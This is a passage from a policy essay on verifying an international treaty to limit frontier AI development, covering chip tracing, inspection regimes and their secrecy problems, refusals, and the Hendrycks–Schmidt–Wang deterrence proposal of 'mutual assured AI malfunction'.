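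Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as training. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using AI to screen code at high-risk organisations and placing full-time auditors there, much as American nuclear plants have had inspectors on site since 1978.

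These measures might slow research, but they are much less convincing than chip counts, because a researcher can come up with a new idea without large facilities. The better argument is that testing ideas takes a lot of compute, so a limit on training would itself slow the search for better algorithms. That could keep a treaty workable for longer, but probably not forever.

Chips already in circulation are a more immediate problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who think investigators could trace many of the rest but might still be missing about a million. Smugglers probably brought in many of China's chips, so even the Chinese government may not know where all of them are.

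A million missing chips are less dangerous while they are scattered. Using a million H100s together would take about 1.3 gigawatts of power. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so the hidden stock would shrink if inspectors tracked all the new ones. In the meantime, governments could compare sales records with declarations and pay owners to hand chips over.

MIRI's timetable for this looks optimistic. It calls for inspectors to be monitoring every group of more than 10,000 H100s on day 1, every group above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. Most large AI sites are well known, but inspectors would also have to rule out hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately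 hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A site at the upper end of that range could repeat Grok 4's training in a few months.

### Secrets and refusals

Inspectors could spy. An American company would worry that Chinese inspectors would steal a model, and Beijing would worry about Americans seeing military or political data. The usual answer is to let inspectors learn only whether the operator is complying. Monitoring devices could analyse data inside the building and report only the result, after both sides had examined the devices for hidden functions. The MIRI draft would also stop inspectors from taking away data or storage devices, and would allow more automated checks at sensitive sites.

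Arms control offers some precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving certain former missile factories, but couldn't enter the factories themselves. An AI inspector would probably need to know more, because a forbidden calculation is much harder to recognise than a truck that can carry a missile. Until the privacy technology is ready, both governments would have to accept some risk to their secrets or some uncertainty about the other's conduct.

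Either government could also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues point out that the nuclear non-proliferation system treats a refusal as a sign of a violation, and an AI treaty could do the same. Inspectors still wouldn't learn what was inside, but the other government would know that the agreement might be failing.

The MIRI draft seems to make it too easy to refuse an inspection. Surprise inspections need the approval of a council that acts by consensus and initially consists of the United States and China. Read literally, this would let either country block an inspection of its own sites. There would also be little time to respond, because an openly defiant government with 100,000 chips could pass the draft's limit in three hours. That government would need longer to build superintelligence, if it could do so at all, but other countries would want to agree on their response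 before any dispute began.

### Deterrence instead of trust

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that rivals rely mainly on threats. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang is the executive who bought the "AI War" advertisement. They call their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

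Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, like Katzke and Futerman, expect rivals to sabotage any country's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, first with cyberattacks and, in an extreme case, by bombing data centres. But they think each country would foresee this and so not try. They think something like this standoff already exists, and they would make it more stable by clarifying which projects would provoke an attack, agreeing on how a conflict might escalate, building data centres far from cities and allowing some inspections.

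Deterrence through the threat of sabotage could work even if Beijing didn't believe that AI might escape human control, because Beijing would only have to fear American domination. It also gives the United States a reason not to race even if China won't promise to stop. If China could and would wreck an American superintelligence project, America couldn't count on winning by going faster.

But sabotage requires much of the same information as verification. A government has to know where its rival's project is and how close it is to success, possibly without help from inspectors. A rise in a data centre's electricity use is a much less clear warning than a nuclear missile launch. The government could miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or mistake a large but ordinary training run for an attempt at domination.

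Governments also might not carry out the threat. An American president might hesitate to bomb a data centre in China, a nuclear power, over a danger that experts still dispute. If China expected him to hesitate, it might carry on. An attack could start the war that Katzke and Futerman warned of.

Sabotage might also only delay a project. The developers could repair the damage, spread their chips among more sites or protect them better, and the next attack would have to be more destructive. The threat is meant to deter a sudden bid for dominance, so it might not stop two countries from improving their models gradually, each staying just below the point at which the other would strike.

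The MIRI draft also allows members to disrupt a dangerous project if diplomacy and sanctions fail. But by then members would have agreed what was forbidden, and inspectors would have had a chance to check whether a suspicious data centre was training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions.
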